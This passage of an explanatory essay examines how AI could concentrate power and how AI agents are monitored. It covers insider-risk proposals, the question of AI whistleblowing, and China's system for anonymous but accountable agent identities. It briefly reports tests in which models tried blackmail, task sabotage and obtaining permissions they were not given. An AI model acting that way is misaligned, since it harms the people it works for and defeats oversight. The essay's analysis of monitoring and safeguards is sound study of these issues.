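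The evidence for that hope is mixed. The FBI accepted software changes that sharply reduced its searches, but President Trump removed inspectors general and members of the privacy oversight board with little difficulty. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also suggests that a government unhappy with one supplier's terms can turn to another. Controls are likely to last longer if the logs are held by people the leader does not control. Forethought suggests giving information about advanced AI projects to legislators from every major party, independent auditors and many of the project's own employees.

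### Other limits on concentrated control

AI review could also leave people with more privacy than human review. If 350 people review an employer's 500,000 messages, humans see all of them. If a model reviews them and passes on 1%, no human sees the other 495,000. Many employees might prefer AI review, since those in the scenario study on monitoring data minded more when managers could see it. The benefit lasts only as long as the employer keeps the model's task narrow. The law sets such a limit for Britain's bank checks, but an administrator can change most workplace systems by typing a new instruction.

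Courts can still stop automated systems. Judges stopped the tax agency's bulk matching and SyRI, and neither case required anyone inside government to refuse an order. But the judges acted after officials had used the data, and a fast seizure of power might be over before a court could hear the case.

Competition between AI companies also makes exclusive access less likely. Axios reports that cheap Chinese models, which anyone can download, have put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. An opposition party or newspaper can use the same models as the government to search public records for abuse. But the danger Forethought describes comes from models that companies use internally and haven't released, so a competitive public market only partly addresses it. Some people favour combining all advanced AI work in one secure national project. Forethought concedes that this could make models harder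 to steal and reduce reckless competition, but warns that it would also give a few people control of all that work.

Leaks still occur despite monitoring. For example, the report that OpenAI used a special version of ChatGPT to find leakers came from an unnamed source. This is reassuring about organisations with many employees, but less so about the automated ones in these scenarios, which would have almost no people who could leak.

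AI systems might fill some of that gap. Forethought wants developers to train them to refuse to help with a coup and to alert independent people if someone asks for such help. Security specialists may see these alerts as a threat. Pistillo and colleagues list whistleblowing by AI models among the actions that could make them insider risks, because it could involve covertly leaking classified information. The proposals are compatible if the organisation sets up an approved reporting channel in advance. But the channel has to lead to someone the organisation's leader doesn't control, because the leader may be the person planning the coup.

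### Watching AI agents without watching people

AI agents increasingly have the access that makes human insiders dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues note that the Pentagon's AI platform has reached more than 1.3 million users and agents built on it can work with sensitive unclassified data. In tests, models have tried to blackmail people, sabotage tasks and obtain permissions they weren't given. These results are a good reason to check how models behave in ordinary use, which the tests don't show. Most American insider-threat rules refer only to persons, so they may not cover software.

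The memo recommends testing each model in realistic conditions, monitoring it continuously after deployment, and blocking harmful actions. This monitoring could easily extend to staff. If an agent emails a confidential file to a supplier, an investigator needs to see the employee's instructions to find out whether someone told it to. A complete record of the agent's work therefore also shows what the employee asked for and when. Microsoft already uses the prompts that staff type into AI tools as one of its signals of insider risk.

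Tools for monitoring AI can also be used to monitor people. In RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, Martin and Mercer argue that methods for managing human insiders, such as vetting and continuous monitoring, also suit AI. They add that AI could strengthen the vetting of people by analysing large amounts of public data about them. An organisation that buys a system to supervise its AI agents might therefore be able to supervise its staff with little extra effort.

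However, agents differ from people in ways that reduce the need for this kind of monitoring. An employer can test an agent with thousands of fake opportunities to steal before giving it any access, which would be impractical and probably intolerable with staff. It can also limit the agent's access to the files a task requires and revoke it afterwards. The employer doesn't need to study an agent's debts or mood. A log of the agent's actions may be enough for routine supervision, and investigators could read the employee's instructions only after something has gone wrong.

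China has designed a national system along roughly these lines. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it ties each agent to a verified person or organisation without revealing their identity to the businesses the agent deals with. The Ministry of Public Security knows the person's identity but not which agent is theirs. The State Information Center knows each agent's coded reference but not whose reference it is. Only a legal authority that compels both agencies can combine their records.

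The designers of such a system can choose how often an agent must prove its identity, from once per session to once per message. The Chinese system requires proof for each request an agent makes, but only at services that demand accountability. More frequent checks make it easier to trace a harmful act, but they also let the service link more of the agent's activity. An agent that books one person's travel and orders her medicine could reveal a lot about her even without her name.

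He and his colleagues work for organisations involved in the system, and they described it before its planned launch in the third quarter of 2026, so they had no results to report. They openly acknowledge that its main weakness is that the separation rests on rules and institutions, and no mathematical barrier prevents a state that controls both agencies from identifying anyone. Similar technology would protect people better if half of the information belonged to a court or another body that the government can't simply order to hand it over.
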